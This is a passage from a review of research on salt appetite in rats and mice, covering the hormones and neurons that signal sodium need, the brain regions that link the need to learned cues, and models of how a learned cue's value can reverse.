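Habit is therefore an unlikely cause of the main result. Lopez and colleagues gave their rats only four sessions of lever training, and the rats responded to a change in thirst once they had the relevant experience. Habit is even less likely to explain the results with two-action chains. In the 2005 experiments, the second action changed immediately, even though the rats had practised it for a whole session before learning the first, so if either action had become a habit, it should have been the second.

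### Comparing the explanations

The table compares four explanations with the main results. The entries show what each explanation predicts without added assumptions, such as generalisation from earlier experience.

| Experiment and result | Pavlovian responses change at once, instrumental actions do not | Steps close to the outcome change at once | Salt need is special | Habit prevents change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
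| Salt lever: rats approach it on its first appearance in the new need | Correct | Correct, if all eight seconds count as close | Correct | Wrong: predicts continued avoidance |
| Hunger to thirst: no preference for the sugar-water action until rats have drunk sugar water while thirsty | Correct about the failure; incentive learning must explain the later change | Correct about the failure; incentive learning must explain the later change | Correct about the failure, no prediction about the later change | Wrong: predicts no later change either |
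| Lever and flap: only flap opening changes at once | Wrong, unless the sight of the flap acts as a cue | Correct | Wrong: predicts no immediate change for food | Wrong, unless only the lever became a habit |
| Two-action chain: only the second action changes at once | Wrong, unless the sight of the second lever or chain acts as a cue | Correct | Wrong: predicts no immediate change for food | Wrong: the second action had more practice |
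| Dilute sugar water: thirsty rats prefer it at once | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sodium need: pressing rises whether or not the lever produced salt | Correct, with the cage as the cue | Correct, because the cage was there when salt arrived | Correct about the rise, no reason for the lever's outcome not to matter | Wrong: predicts no rise |

The idea that salt is special is weaker than it first appears, because other needs can also change behavior immediately. There is good evolutionary reason for rats to have an inborn response to sodium, and this may make the effect unusually strong. But hungry rats open a food flap without any incentive learning. In an experiment by Perks and Clifton that Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe, rats' preference for a place where they had found food or drink also depended on whether they were hungry or thirsty, even if they had never consumed it there in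 that state. Moreover, when salt need did increase lever pressing, the rats showed no sign of choosing the lever for its result.

That leaves Pavlovian control and closeness to the outcome, which are hard to separate because Pavlovian cues usually come just before their outcomes. Byrnes doubts that the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning matters as much to the rat as it does to an experimenter. He gives the example of rats that had walked down an alley to an empty box. Experimenters then placed them directly in the box with food in it, and at their next opportunity the rats ran down the alley. Some psychologists count this as Pavlovian because running had never produced food. Byrnes thinks it is simpler to say that the rats imagined reaching the food and set off to get it.

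A lever that a rat can push either left or right could help to decide between the two explanations. Pushing it one way would squirt salt water straight into the rat's mouth, and pushing it the other way would squirt in a different solution. The rat would see the same lever in the same cage either way, so seeing it could not favour one direction. If closeness is what matters, a rat that needs salt for the first time should push in the salt direction from the start, even in extinction, when neither push delivers any solution. If the need acts only through Pavlovian cues, the rat should push more in both directions equally.

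## How does the brain register a lack of sodium?

Much of the day-long delay between a rat's loss of sodium and its full appetite for salt seems to come from how the brain detects the shortage. The brain relies mainly on two hormones, one of which works by slowly changing the properties of a few hundred neurons.

### Two hormones and a few hundred neurons

An animal that loses sodium also loses fluid from its blood. The kidneys respond by releasing renin, an enzyme that starts the production of the hormone angiotensin II. Angiotensin II makes the adrenal glands release the sodium-saving hormone aldosterone (Baumer-Harrison, Breza and colleagues, 2023, *Sodium Intake and Disease*). Both hormones also act on the brain. Angiotensin II acts on the subfornical organ, a small forebrain structure where substances pass easily from the blood to the neurons.

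Aldosterone acts further back, in the nucleus of the solitary tract, the part of the brainstem that receives signals from the tongue and the internal organs. A small group of neurons there contains an enzyme called HSD2. The receptor that binds aldosterone also binds cortisol and similar hormones, which are about a hundred times as plentiful in the blood. HSD2 breaks down these other hormones, leaving the receptor free to respond to aldosterone. Gasparini, Peltekian and colleagues (2024), in *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons*, estimate that a mouse has about 240 of these neurons, and they also found about 1,000 in each human brain they examined.

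To see what HSD2 neurons do, Gasparini and colleagues gave them an artificial receptor that responds to a particular drug. When they infused the drug continuously, the mice drank much more 3% salt solution but no more water. They then infused aldosterone close to the neurons in other mice, which also drank more of the salt solution. The same dose had no effect when they infused it into a fluid-filled cavity in the forebrain. After they used a toxin to kill more than half of the HSD2 neurons, aldosterone no longer made the mice drink salt. Killing a larger group of neighbouring neurons made no difference.

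These mice had plenty of sodium, and Gasparini and colleagues did not repeat the last experiment in sodium-deficient mice. The brain probably registers a real shortage through other pathways as well. According to *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure*, a review of this research, suppressing HSD2 neurons does not completely remove salt appetite.

### Why the appetite takes hours to appear

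When Gasparini and colleagues stimulated the HSD2 neurons directly, salt intake peaked within a day. When they infused aldosterone, intake rose gradually and levelled off after about a week. The slow step therefore seems to come before the neurons fire.

Aldosterone excites these neurons indirectly, by entering them, binding to its receptor and changing which genes are active. *Brain sodium sensing* describes how, on a long low-sodium diet, aldosterone changes the neurons' ion channels and they begin to fire spontaneously. A cell needs time to make new channels, so a delay of hours or days is unsurprising.

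The barrier between blood and brain probably adds to the delay. After about a week on a low-sodium diet, mice had 113 to 414 nanograms of aldosterone per decilitre of blood, but only 19 to 47 per decilitre of the fluid around the brain. Gasparini and colleagues point out that the kidneys respond fully to 100 nanograms or less, while the appetite needs considerably more. So an animal with a small deficit will save sodium before it starts to look for any. This may be why the rats that Rowland describes tolerated a small deficit.

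### Why two hormones?

The neuroscientist Alan Epstein proposed that the two hormones produce the appetite together. *Salt appetite*, Stellar's lecture on the work of Epstein's laboratory, describes the main evidence. Rats drank a lot of salt solution when they received angiotensin II and an aldosterone-like hormone together, in doses too small to have an effect separately. The combination also made rats run quickly down an alley for a few drops of 3% salt solution. When experimenters blocked the action of either hormone in the brains of sodium-depleted rats, the rats drank about half as much salt solution as usual, and blocking both hormones eliminated the appetite.

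Gasparini and colleagues question whether the appetite depends on this synergy, because aldosterone alone made their mice drink salt water, and aldosterone lowers angiotensin II. Angiotensin II can also work without aldosterone. Stellar describes a three-year-old boy who ate salt by the teaspoonful and died within a week of a hospital putting him on a low-salt diet. Tumours had destroyed his adrenal glands, so he could have been making little, if any, aldosterone. Rats without adrenal glands also have a strong appetite for salt, and blocking angiotensin II in their brains removes it. The findings are compatible if a large amount of either hormone is enough to produce the appetite and smaller amounts of the two add up.

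Using both hormones may also make the signal more specific. Angiotensin II rises when an animal loses fluid, and it causes thirst as well as salt appetite. Aldosterone rises when an animal takes in a lot of potassium. A rise in both is better evidence of a sodium shortage than a rise in either alone. This is a guess about why the system evolved, and no experiment here tests it.

The two signals meet in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a forebrain structure closely connected with the amygdala. Both the HSD2 neurons and the subfornical organ neurons that respond to angiotensin II send fibres to its lower part. *Sodium Homeostasis, a Balance Necessary for Life* reports that damage to this area made sodium-depleted mice drink much less salt solution.

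Researchers have not settled whether HSD2 neurons can produce sodium appetite without angiotensin II. *Brain sodium sensing* cites experiments in which stimulating the neurons had no effect unless the animals also received angiotensin II, but Gasparini and colleagues found that stimulation alone had a large effect. Their mice would still have been making ordinary amounts of angiotensin II, so the result does not show that the neurons can work without it.

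### Neurons that drive an animal to salt

HSD2 neurons also send fibres to the pre-locus coeruleus, a small region nearby in the hindbrain. *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* (Lee, Augustine and colleagues, 2019) found that sodium depletion activated about 60% of the excitatory neurons there, while water deprivation did not. Nearly all the activated neurons produced prodynorphin, from which the brain makes one of its own opioids. When Lee and colleagues killed the HSD2 neurons, depletion activated far fewer prodynorphin neurons.

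Lee and colleagues then gave the prodynorphin neurons a light-sensitive channel, so that light from an optical fibre made the neurons fire. Mice with no need for sodium drank a salt solution of about 3%, which they normally avoid, and even licked rock salt, but only if the salt was available while the light was on. When the researchers used a different channel to silence the same neurons in sodium-depleted mice, the mice took in 75% less sodium, by Rowland's account.

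The mice disliked having the neurons stimulated. They avoided the side of a box where the light came on, and they repeatedly pressed a lever that paused the light for 20 seconds. A lack of sodium may therefore feel unpleasant, and the relief explanation of the salt-lever experiment depends on this. But these mice learned from experience that pressing the lever stopped the stimulation, and Robinson and Berridge's rats had no such experience.

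Other neurons hold the appetite back when the body has enough sodium. *A neural basis for tonic suppression of sodium appetite* (Park, Williams and colleagues, 2020) identified one such group in the lateral parabrachial nucleus, also in the hindbrain.

The hindbrain thus contains neurons that detect aldosterone, neurons that drive salt intake and the first relay for taste, but it cannot produce an appetite for salt by itself. Stellar describes experiments in which Harvey Grill and colleagues disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem in rats and put salt solution into their mouths. Sodium depletion did not make these rats swallow more of the solution or show more positive facial reactions to it. Hunger still made similar rats accept more sugar solution, so the surgery had not simply abolished their ability to respond. Since rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned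 about salt, the part of the forebrain needed for the appetite probably lies beneath the neocortex.

### More attraction and less aversion

A depleted animal could drink strong salt solution because it finds sodium more attractive, because it minds the harshness of the solution less, or both. Nakajima (2024) explains in *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons* that mice like sodium below about 100 millimoles per litre and detect these concentrations through a sodium channel, but avoid it above about 300, where salt also activates cells that normally respond to bitter substances. The 3% solution in many of these experiments contains about 500 millimoles per litre, and Robinson and Berridge's 9% solution contains about 1,500.

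The prodynorphin neurons increase the attraction to sodium, and a separate group of neurons in the subfornical organ, which have a receptor called Ptger3, reduces the aversion. When experimenters activated the Ptger3 neurons with light, thirsty mice licked strong salt solutions that they would usually have rejected.

Zhang (2026), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence*, a doctoral thesis from the laboratory that identified both groups, reports that the Ptger3 neurons are necessary and sufficient for this tolerance. They work independently of the appetite circuit and affect the response to bitter and sour tastes, which strong salt resembles. Ptger3 is a receptor for prostaglandin E2, a molecule better known for its role in inflammation. Zhang finds that the change in taste depends partly on this molecule, so angiotensin II and aldosterone are not the only chemical signals involved.

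Hunger also affects responses to taste in two separate ways. Nakajima describes experiments in which one pathway from the hypothalamus made hungry mice keener on sweet tastes, and another made them more tolerant of bitter ones.

Tolerance alone would not explain why the rats seized and gnawed the salt lever. A rat that expected the strong solution to be merely bearable might stop running away from the lever, but it would have no reason to seize it. The attraction to sodium must also have affected the rats' response, even though they had no salt on their tongues at the time.

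### How an animal recognises salt

The epithelial sodium channel, which lets sodium ions into taste bud cells, detects weak salt solutions. In the 1980s, John DeSimone and colleagues put amiloride, a drug that blocks this channel, on rats' tongues. According to Baumer-Harrison and colleagues, the drug reduced the response of the main taste nerve from the front of the tongue to sodium chloride, but not to potassium chloride. This fits the preference of Handal's sodium-depleted rats for sodium salts.

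Lee and colleagues recorded from the prodynorphin neurons while depleted mice drank, and found that this taste quietens them. Salt solution quickly reduced the neurons' activity, and one second of licking was enough to keep it low for several minutes. Water, potassium chloride and an empty bottle had no such effect. Salt solution also had no such effect when the mice received amiloride, even though they were still swallowing sodium. The signal travels at least partly through the upper part of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, where inhibitory neurons respond to the taste and quieten the prodynorphin neurons.

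Next, Lee and colleagues put salt solution directly into the stomachs of depleted mice. The neurons stayed active, and the mice then drank as much salt as before. Only an infusion lasting about two hours clearly reduced their appetite. By contrast, water in the stomach soon reduced drinking in thirsty mice, and glucose soon reduced eating in hungry ones. So for the first hour or so, the appetite depends more on the taste of sodium than on how much the animal has swallowed.

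Relying on taste can also mislead an animal. Lithium ions pass through the same channel as sodium, and lithium chloride tastes much like table salt to a rat. Sodium-depleted rats will therefore drink it at first, even though it contains no sodium and makes them ill. This mistake is consistent with an innate rule to approach this taste when sodium is low, but not with one that identifies sodium by its effect on the body. The taste rule would seldom do harm in the wild, where animals rarely come across concentrated lithium salts.

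Lee and colleagues did not include a learned cue for salt in any of their recordings. They note that hunger neurons become less active when an animal merely expects food, but it is still unknown whether expecting salt has the same effect on the prodynorphin neurons. If it does, that would show that a learned prediction can affect the neurons that represent the need.

### How experience changes the appetite

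Rats that have been short of sodium once react more strongly the next time. In the experiments Stellar describes, they drank almost twice as much 3% salt solution after a second depletion as after the first. After four depletions, they drank a lot of it even when they didn't need sodium.

The rats might have learned during the first depletion that drinking salt solution made them feel better. But rats that had no salt solution the first time, and made up the loss from their ordinary food, also drank more the next time. That food was rich in salt, so this comparison does not completely rule out learning. Stronger evidence comes from rats that had received only the two hormones, without any depletion. They also drank more when they were later depleted for the first time. The hormones themselves seem to make the brain more responsive, and Stellar mentions a lasting increase in the brain's receptors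 for angiotensin II as a possible reason.

Female rats drank nearly twice as much as males, and their intake rose more after repeated depletions. All of Robinson and Berridge's rats were female, so the reversal at the salt lever might be weaker in males.

Experience can also make rats avoid salt. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) gave male rats only a 2% salt solution to drink for 24 hours. Untreated rats prefer a 0.9% solution to water, but a week later these rats preferred water, and they still did after 35 days. They avoided salt in concentrations as low as 0.0125% but liked sugar water as much as ever. An injection of angiotensin II made them thirsty but didn't restore their liking for salt. Greenwood and colleagues suspect that the strong solution made the rats feel ill and that they learned to avoid its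 taste.

Despite the paper's title, these rats were not short of sodium when they made their choices, so the experiment measured an everyday preference and not the appetite that follows depletion. A shortage might well have overcome the aversion, as it did in Robinson and Berridge's rats. Those rats had received dozens of squirts of a far stronger solution, though the amounts were probably too small to make them ill.

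### What "innate" can mean

Epstein and Stellar called salt appetite innate in 1955 because rats without adrenal glands drank large amounts of salt solution in their first one-hour test, before they could have learned much about its benefits. "Innate" here means that an animal does not have to learn that salt relieves the shortage. Hormones, earlier depletions and sex still change the strength of the appetite, and early life may also affect it. Baumer-Harrison and colleagues cite studies in which rats exposed to a lot of salt before and soon after birth preferred more of it as adults, and Weisinger and Woods's experiment suggests that the response to aldosterone may depend partly on early experience.

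The most plausibly innate part is a connection between a lack of sodium, which the brain detects largely through hormones, and the taste of sodium, which it detects through a channel on the tongue. A metal lever does not activate this channel, so the connection can make the lever attractive only if something the rat has learned can take the place of the taste.

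## Where do the need and the learned prediction meet in the brain?

When a rat needs salt for the first time, neurons in its ventral pallidum fire strongly to a sound that has only ever come before a squirt of disgusting salt water. This firing shows that the brain has combined the need with the learned prediction, but not where. The ventral pallidum may combine them itself, or it may receive the combined signal from other regions.

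Many recordings that seem relevant here used the taste of salt instead of a cue. If a region responds differently to the taste when the animal is short of salt, it has combined the need with a taste, which an inherited connection could do without learning. If its response to a cue for salt changes before the animal has tasted salt in that state, a learned prediction is involved too. Neither kind of recording shows that the behaviour depends on the region. To test that, an experimenter has to switch the region off and see whether the rat still seeks salt.

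### When salt is on the tongue

*Ventral Pallidum Firing Codes Hedonic Reward* (2006) compared how pallidal neurons fired when rats tasted an intensely salty solution in their normal state and when they needed salt. Peak firing roughly doubled when the rats needed salt, as their reactions changed from disgust to "liking". Firing to sugar was high in both states.

Dopamine changes in a similar way. Fortin and Roitman (2018) ran fluids into rats' mouths and used a fine electrode to measure dopamine in the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine rose only when the fluid met a need the rat had at the time. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) report in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* that amiloride on the tongue blocks the dopamine response to salt, so the response depends on the sodium channel that detects the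 taste. They also report that the first infusion of salt already produces a response, so the rat does not have to learn that salt is now good.

Fortin and Roitman also found a possible route by which the need for sodium could influence dopamine neurons. Some brainstem neurons that become active during sodium depletion send fibres directly to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons.

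In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), Jeroen Verharen and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons using fibre photometry, in which the neurons make a protein that glows when they are active and an optical fibre picks up the light. Six hungry rats heard a five-second tone and could then lick a spout. The spout delivered sugar solution on three quarters of the trials and a salt solution of about 1.75% on the rest. In their normal state, the rats stopped licking when they got salt, and dopamine activity fell below its baseline. A day after an injection of furosemide, they licked eagerly, and salt produced a larger dopamine response than sugar did.

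The depleted rats also licked slightly more during the tone, but this does not show that they had revalued a cue. The same tone came before both liquids, so the rats could not use it to predict salt. They also tasted salt throughout the session and could have learned that the spout was now worth more.

### Does the appetite need dopamine?

Verharen and colleagues then blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens of six rats. The salt-depleted rats drank as much salt solution as before. In earlier experiments that they cite, rats also kept their salt appetite after researchers destroyed the ventral tegmental area or the dopamine fibres throughout the brain.

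Silencing the whole accumbens had a larger effect. After an infusion of drugs that inhibit its neurons, seven rats started bouts of drinking salt less often, but each bout lasted as long as usual. Verharen and colleagues interpret this as a loss of motivation for salt but not of enjoyment, and conclude that the accumbens is essential for the motivational part of the appetite.

The data do not quite support a claim that strong. The infusion's effect did not differ reliably between depleted and normal rats, and the depleted rats still averaged 323 licks at the salt spout in an hour, compared with about four for water. The accumbens seems to contribute to drinking in general, and a need for salt can still increase salt drinking when most of the accumbens is silent. With seven rats, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two states.

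Even if rats don't need dopamine to drink salt solution, it could still matter for approaching a lever that predicts salt. The rats in these drug tests had a bottle of salt solution in front of them, so the results don't show that a salt cue works without dopamine. Verharen and colleagues limit their conclusion to salt that an animal can drink without effort. In Wassum and colleagues' experiments, blocking dopamine stopped a food cue from increasing the rats' approach to food.

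### A sound that the rat cannot chase

Amy Tindell and colleagues (2009) recorded the response to a salt cue before the rats had tasted salt in the new state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, from the same laboratory, describes the experiment. Rats in their normal state learned that one sound came before a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater, a second before a pleasant sugar solution, and a third before nothing. Fine wires recorded the activity of neurons in the ventral pallidum, which at this stage fired strongly only in response to the sugar sound.

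The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium overnight with furosemide and DOCA and played the sounds again, several times each, without any salt or sugar. The salt sound now produced at least as much firing as the sugar sound. Firing to the other two sounds did not increase.

Because a sound fills the chamber, the rat has no object to run to or gnaw, such as the lever in the Fos experiment. It could still turn its head or move its mouth, so the design reduces the effect of movement on the firing but doesn't remove it.

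These recordings are the best evidence that a new need changes the brain's response to a particular learned cue, but they are weaker evidence of where the change begins. Berridge's group regards the ventral pallidum as a final common path for motivation because it receives much of the output of the accumbens and its associated circuits. If so, its neurons should show the change even if the need and the prediction met somewhere else.

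The firing also does not show whether the cue went from bad to good or only from unimportant to important. A firing rate cannot be negative, so a rise from low to high is compatible with either. *A Neural Computational Model* acknowledges this difficulty. The evidence that the cue's value reverses comes from the behaviour of the rats, which first fled the lever and then sought it out.

### Does dopamine respond to the cue at once?

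Dopamine could plausibly be the signal that changes the response in the pallidum. In another experiment from the same laboratory, rats learned that one cue came before a second, which came just before sugar. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine, strengthened pallidal firing mainly to the second cue. Extra dopamine activity can therefore increase the response to a cue, but this experiment doesn't show that a need for salt works in the same way.

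Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, tested this more directly by measuring brief dopamine release in the accumbens while rats received a strong salt solution and a cue that predicted it. The response to the taste of salt changed with sodium depletion regardless of the rats' earlier experience, but the response to the cue developed only after the rats had repeatedly experienced the cue with salt that they found good. After that, the size of the cue response depended on whether the rats currently lacked sodium.

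This result fits poorly with the view that a burst of dopamine gives the salt cue its new value. On that view, the cue should have triggered dopamine release as soon as the rats needed salt. The result looks more like incentive learning.

Robinson and Berridge found a rise in Fos in the ventral tegmental area, but this does not establish whether dopamine neurons responded when the cue was first encountered in the new need. The area also contains other types of neurons, and Fos builds up too slowly to isolate the first response to the cue. Cone and colleagues could also have missed a slower rise in dopamine, or release outside the spots where they recorded. The simplest interpretation is that cues can become attractive in a new need before the usual dopamine response to them has formed. Confirming this would require an experiment that measures approach and dopamine together on the first encounter.

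### Switching off the ventral pallidum

In *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking*, Chang, Smedley and colleagues (2017) used light to inhibit ventral pallidum neurons while rats newly in need of salt searched for it, which Tindell's experiment could not do. Using light let them confine the inhibition to the test.

The rats first learned that one chamber contained sugar solution and another salt solution. Neuronline's *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning* describes how the experimenters let them explore both chambers without sugar or salt, retrained them, and then depleted them of sodium for the first time. The rats explored the chambers again, still without sugar or salt, while light silenced part of the ventral pallidum.

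Salt-depleted rats normally spend more time in the salt chamber than they did before. Silencing the front and central part of the pallidum reduced this increase. In a later test with salt available, silencing the same part had little effect on how much the rats drank. They evidently still had the appetite and could still move and swallow, but they had partly lost the tendency to go where they had learned to expect salt.

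Silencing the rear part, where Tindell and colleagues had recorded the strong response to the salt sound, had no effect on either test. So the neurons with the clearest signal may not be the ones that make the rat go to the salt. However, the two experiments used different kinds of cue, and the response to a chamber may depend on different neurons than the response to a sound. Robinson and Berridge found a large increase in Fos in the front half, which agrees better with Chang's results.

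Chang and colleagues' salt solution was mild enough for the rats to drink in training, so the test did not involve reversing a strong aversion. And because they silenced a whole region, the pallidum, they could not tell whether its neurons combine the need with the prediction or pass on the result. In either case, silencing it would keep a rat away from the salt chamber.

### Candidates closer to the need

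The lateral hypothalamus is well placed to combine the need with the learned prediction. Hurley and Johnson (2014), in *The role of the lateral hypothalamus and orexin in ingestive behavior*, note that the forebrain structures that monitor body fluids, including the subfornical organ, send fibres to the lateral hypothalamus and its surroundings, which project to the ventral tegmental area. The forebrain structures do not seem to send fibres directly to the ventral tegmental area or the accumbens. Some of the neurons projecting from the lateral hypothalamus and its surroundings release orexin, a chemical messenger involved in arousal and appetite. When Hurley and Johnson's laboratory blocked orexin receptors in the ventral tegmental area, depleted rats took in less water and salt.

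The lateral hypothalamus also receives learned information. Its orexin neurons become active in places that rats associate with drugs or sex, and male rats without these neurons do not come to prefer a place where they have mated. Hurley and Johnson propose that the region combines information about bodily needs and learned rewards, then sends the result to the dopamine system.

Their proposal fits the anatomy, but the evidence for its two halves comes from separate experiments, some on learned places unrelated to salt and others on salt without a learned cue. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus can also stop a rat from eating and drinking altogether, so a rat with this damage might ignore a salt lever because it has no appetite. Damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala is hard to interpret for the same reason, since *Parallels and Overlap* (Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, 2018) cites experiments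 in which it disrupted salt drinking after depletion. Chang and colleagues' drinking test is useful because it distinguishes losing the appetite from failing to apply it to a place.

### Is the cortex necessary?

Most studies of which brain regions revaluation requires have made a food less attractive. Gallagher, McMahan and Schoenbaum (1999), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Representation of Incentive Value in Associative Learning*, taught rats that a light came before food and then paired the food with illness. Afterwards, intact rats refused the food and went to the food cup less often when the light came on. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex also refused the food, but they kept going to the cup when the light came on. They had learned that the food was bad but did not apply this to the light.

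The basolateral amygdala seems to matter at an earlier stage. Pickens and colleagues (2003), in *Different Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Basolateral Amygdala in a Reinforcer Devaluation Task*, damaged one region or the other after the rats had learned about the light. Orbitofrontal damage still prevented the change in behaviour, but amygdala damage no longer did. The amygdala may be needed to link the cue to a particular outcome, and the orbitofrontal cortex to use that link later.

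In *Incentive Memory*, Parkes and Balleine (2013) found a similar division for choices between actions, this time between the basolateral amygdala and the insular cortex, which includes the main cortical area for taste. Rats needed the amygdala to learn a food's new value and the insular cortex to recall it later.

In Wirsig and Grill's 1982 experiment, which tested latent learning about the taste of sodium chloride, rats without a cortex succeeded at the salt task. Given the results above, one would expect them to fail.

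However, the food and salt experiments differ in what the rat has to remember. A rat that falls ill after eating a food has to remember that the food is now bad, and the cortex may be necessary for storing or recalling that memory. In the salt experiment, the rat needs salt for the first time, so it has no such memory. If innate circuits give salt its new value, a link between cue and taste elsewhere in the brain could be enough. This could plausibly reconcile the results, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same rats both tasks.

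Robinson and Berridge devised their lever test some thirty years after Wirsig and Grill's experiment, so there is no evidence on whether salt-hungry rats without a neocortex would rush to a separate object that they had learned to flee. Latent learning about a taste may also be easier than learning about a lever or a sound, since taste signals reach the brainstem and the amygdala without passing through the cortex. The cortex could therefore be necessary for more elaborate predictions even if rats can combine a need with a simple prediction without it.

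### What hunger and thirst add

Researchers have recorded from far more neurons in hungry and thirsty animals than in salt-depleted ones. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats have their fill of either food or sugar solution, then choose between the two. Dopamine release in the accumbens core fell for the reward the rats had just had their fill of, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again.

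In the preprint *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) compared two cues in the same session. Mice heard one tone when they could get food by poking their noses into one port, and another when they could get water from a second port. The researchers tested 11 mice after a night without food or without water. The table gives the dopamine neurons' average peak response to each tone, in standard deviations above baseline.

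| State of the mice | Food cue | Water cue |
|---|---|---|
| Short of food | 7.58 | 4.62 |
| Short of water | 4.41 | 8.40 |

This pattern seems to arise largely within the same dopamine neurons, rather than from separate groups for food and water. When Mamaligas and colleagues imaged single neurons, most responded to both cues (72% in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty ones). Neurons that responded strongly to one cue also tended to respond strongly to the other.

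If hunger made dopamine neurons more excitable overall, it would also strengthen their response to the water cue. The need must therefore act on signals that still distinguish food from water, either before they reach the dopamine neurons or at the specific inputs that carry them.

The need signal can come from AgRP neurons, a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus that promotes hunger. Mamaligas and colleagues used a drug to activate these neurons in mice that had eaten and drunk freely. The average response of dopamine neurons to the food cue rose from 2.40 to 6.05 standard deviations, while the response to the water cue did not change significantly. So AgRP neurons can selectively strengthen the response to a learned food cue, even when the body has no shortage of food.

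AgRP neurons can also affect the cortex. In *Homeostatic Circuits Selectively Gate Food Cue Responses in Insular Cortex*, Livneh and colleagues (2017) found that neurons in the insular cortex of hungry mice responded more strongly to a picture that predicted food than to other pictures. This difference disappeared once the mice were full, but activating AgRP neurons restored it. The team traced a route from AgRP neurons to the insular cortex through the thalamus and the basolateral amygdala, two places where hunger could act on what the mouse has learned.

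Predictions also affect the need signal, since the sight of food alone reduces the activity of AgRP neurons, as Hsu and colleagues describe. It is not obvious how a weaker need signal would draw the animal to food. One possibility is that the weaker signal brings relief, since mice avoid places where experimenters have activated these neurons.

All these animals had been hungry or thirsty before the test, and most had learned the cues in that state. Mamaligas and colleagues, for instance, trained mice that were short of both food and water. The mice could have learned separately what each cue was worth in each state, in which case the need would only have to select the right stored value. The recordings show routes by which a familiar need can change the response to a cue. It is not yet known whether a need that the animal has never experienced uses the same routes.

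### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have blocked a single pathway at the moment an animal first meets a cue while in a new state of need. Chang and colleagues came closest, but they silenced a region rather than a single pathway, and they used a place where the salt had been drinkable.

Such an experiment could follow Robinson and Berridge's training with the 9% solution. The experimenters would give the rats a protein that lets light silence one set of fibres, such as those from the lateral hypothalamus to the ventral tegmental area, or from the basolateral amygdala to the accumbens. They would then deplete the rats of salt for the first time and switch on the light only while the salt lever was out and the rats had no salt to taste. Each rat can be depleted for the first time only once, so each pathway would require its own group of rats, along with a control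 group that received the light without the protein.

If a pathway is necessary for applying the need to the prediction, silencing it should stop the rats from approaching the salt lever. They should still approach the sugar lever and drink salt eagerly when they get it later under the same light. If the rats lost interest in everything, we could conclude only that the pathway supports motivation in general. If they fled the salt lever instead of ignoring it, the old repulsion would still be intact underneath the new attraction.

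Dopamine would be a good first target, because the existing evidence leads to opposite predictions. If the salt lever attracts rats through dopamine in the accumbens, blocking dopamine receptors there should stop the rats from approaching the lever on the first encounter. If Cone and colleagues' finding extends to the lever, it would not yet trigger dopamine release, and the rats should approach it even with the receptors blocked.

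## What calculation could turn a learned prediction into present value?

Suppose a squirt of very salty water is worth −1 to a rat with enough sodium, and a lever has also come to be worth −1 because it predicts the squirt. The rat then needs salt for the first time. It hurries to the lever, so the lever must now be worth something positive, say +1.5, although the rat has tasted no salt since the need began. A cached value changes only through new prediction errors, so the lever's cached value would still be −1. Researchers have proposed several calculations that could make the lever's value positive.

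### A factor for the state of the body

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces one approach to two psychologists. In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational properties of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's current state, just as the pleasantness of the reward does. Food tastes better to a hungry animal, and on this view a food cue also attracts it more.

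Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues turned this idea into an equation in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. They represent the state of the body by a positive number, κ (kappa), which adjusts the reward r that a cue predicts. κ is 1 when the animal is in the same state as during training, more than 1 when an appetite has grown, and less than 1 when the animal is sated. The adjusted reward, r̃, takes one of two forms:

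r̃ = κr (multiplicative)

r̃ = r + ln κ (additive)

Let κ be 12.2, whose natural logarithm is about 2.5. The additive form gives the lever a value of −1 + 2.5 = +1.5. The multiplicative form gives −1 × 12.2 = −12.2, so the rat should flee the lever even harder than before. Since κ is always positive, multiplying by it cannot change the value's sign.

Allowing κ to be negative would not help much. A κ of −1.5 would turn −1 into +1.5, but it would also change the value of a mildly salty drink from +0.5 to −0.75, making the best drink the worst. Zhang and colleagues point out that in real reversals, the outcome an animal liked best often remains the best. The additive form preserves the order, because it raises −1 to +1.5 and the mildly salty drink from +0.5 to +3.

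They keep the multiplicative form for cases in which a value grows or shrinks without changing sign, such as the effect of amphetamine on a sugar cue. Using both forms creates a problem for values near zero. With a κ of 12.2, a drink worth +0.1 would rise to 1.22 under the multiplicative form, and a drink worth −0.1 would rise to 2.4 under the additive form. A rat would then prefer the drink it had slightly disliked to the one it had slightly liked. To avoid this, the theory would need a rule for choosing the form before seeing how the animal behaves.

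There is also no independent measurement of κ. This example uses 12.2 because that number produces +1.5, and any κ above about 2.7 would make the lever's value positive. A fair test would be to estimate κ from a rat's response to one concentration of salt, then use that estimate to predict the rat's response to others.

The model explains why the attraction fades once the need ends. The lever's learned value stays at −1, so the lever becomes repulsive again when κ returns to 1. Robinson and Berridge's rats lost much of their attraction to the lever after five days with free access to salt.

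### How does the need find the right lever?

The rats ignored the lever that predicts nothing, but if one κ applied to every cue, the additive form would raise that lever's value from 0 to 2.5, above the salt lever's. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each appetite its own κ, which acts mainly on the cues for its own reward. But to apply the salt κ to the salt lever alone, the brain has to register that this lever predicts salt, and the lever's learned value of −1 doesn't include that information.

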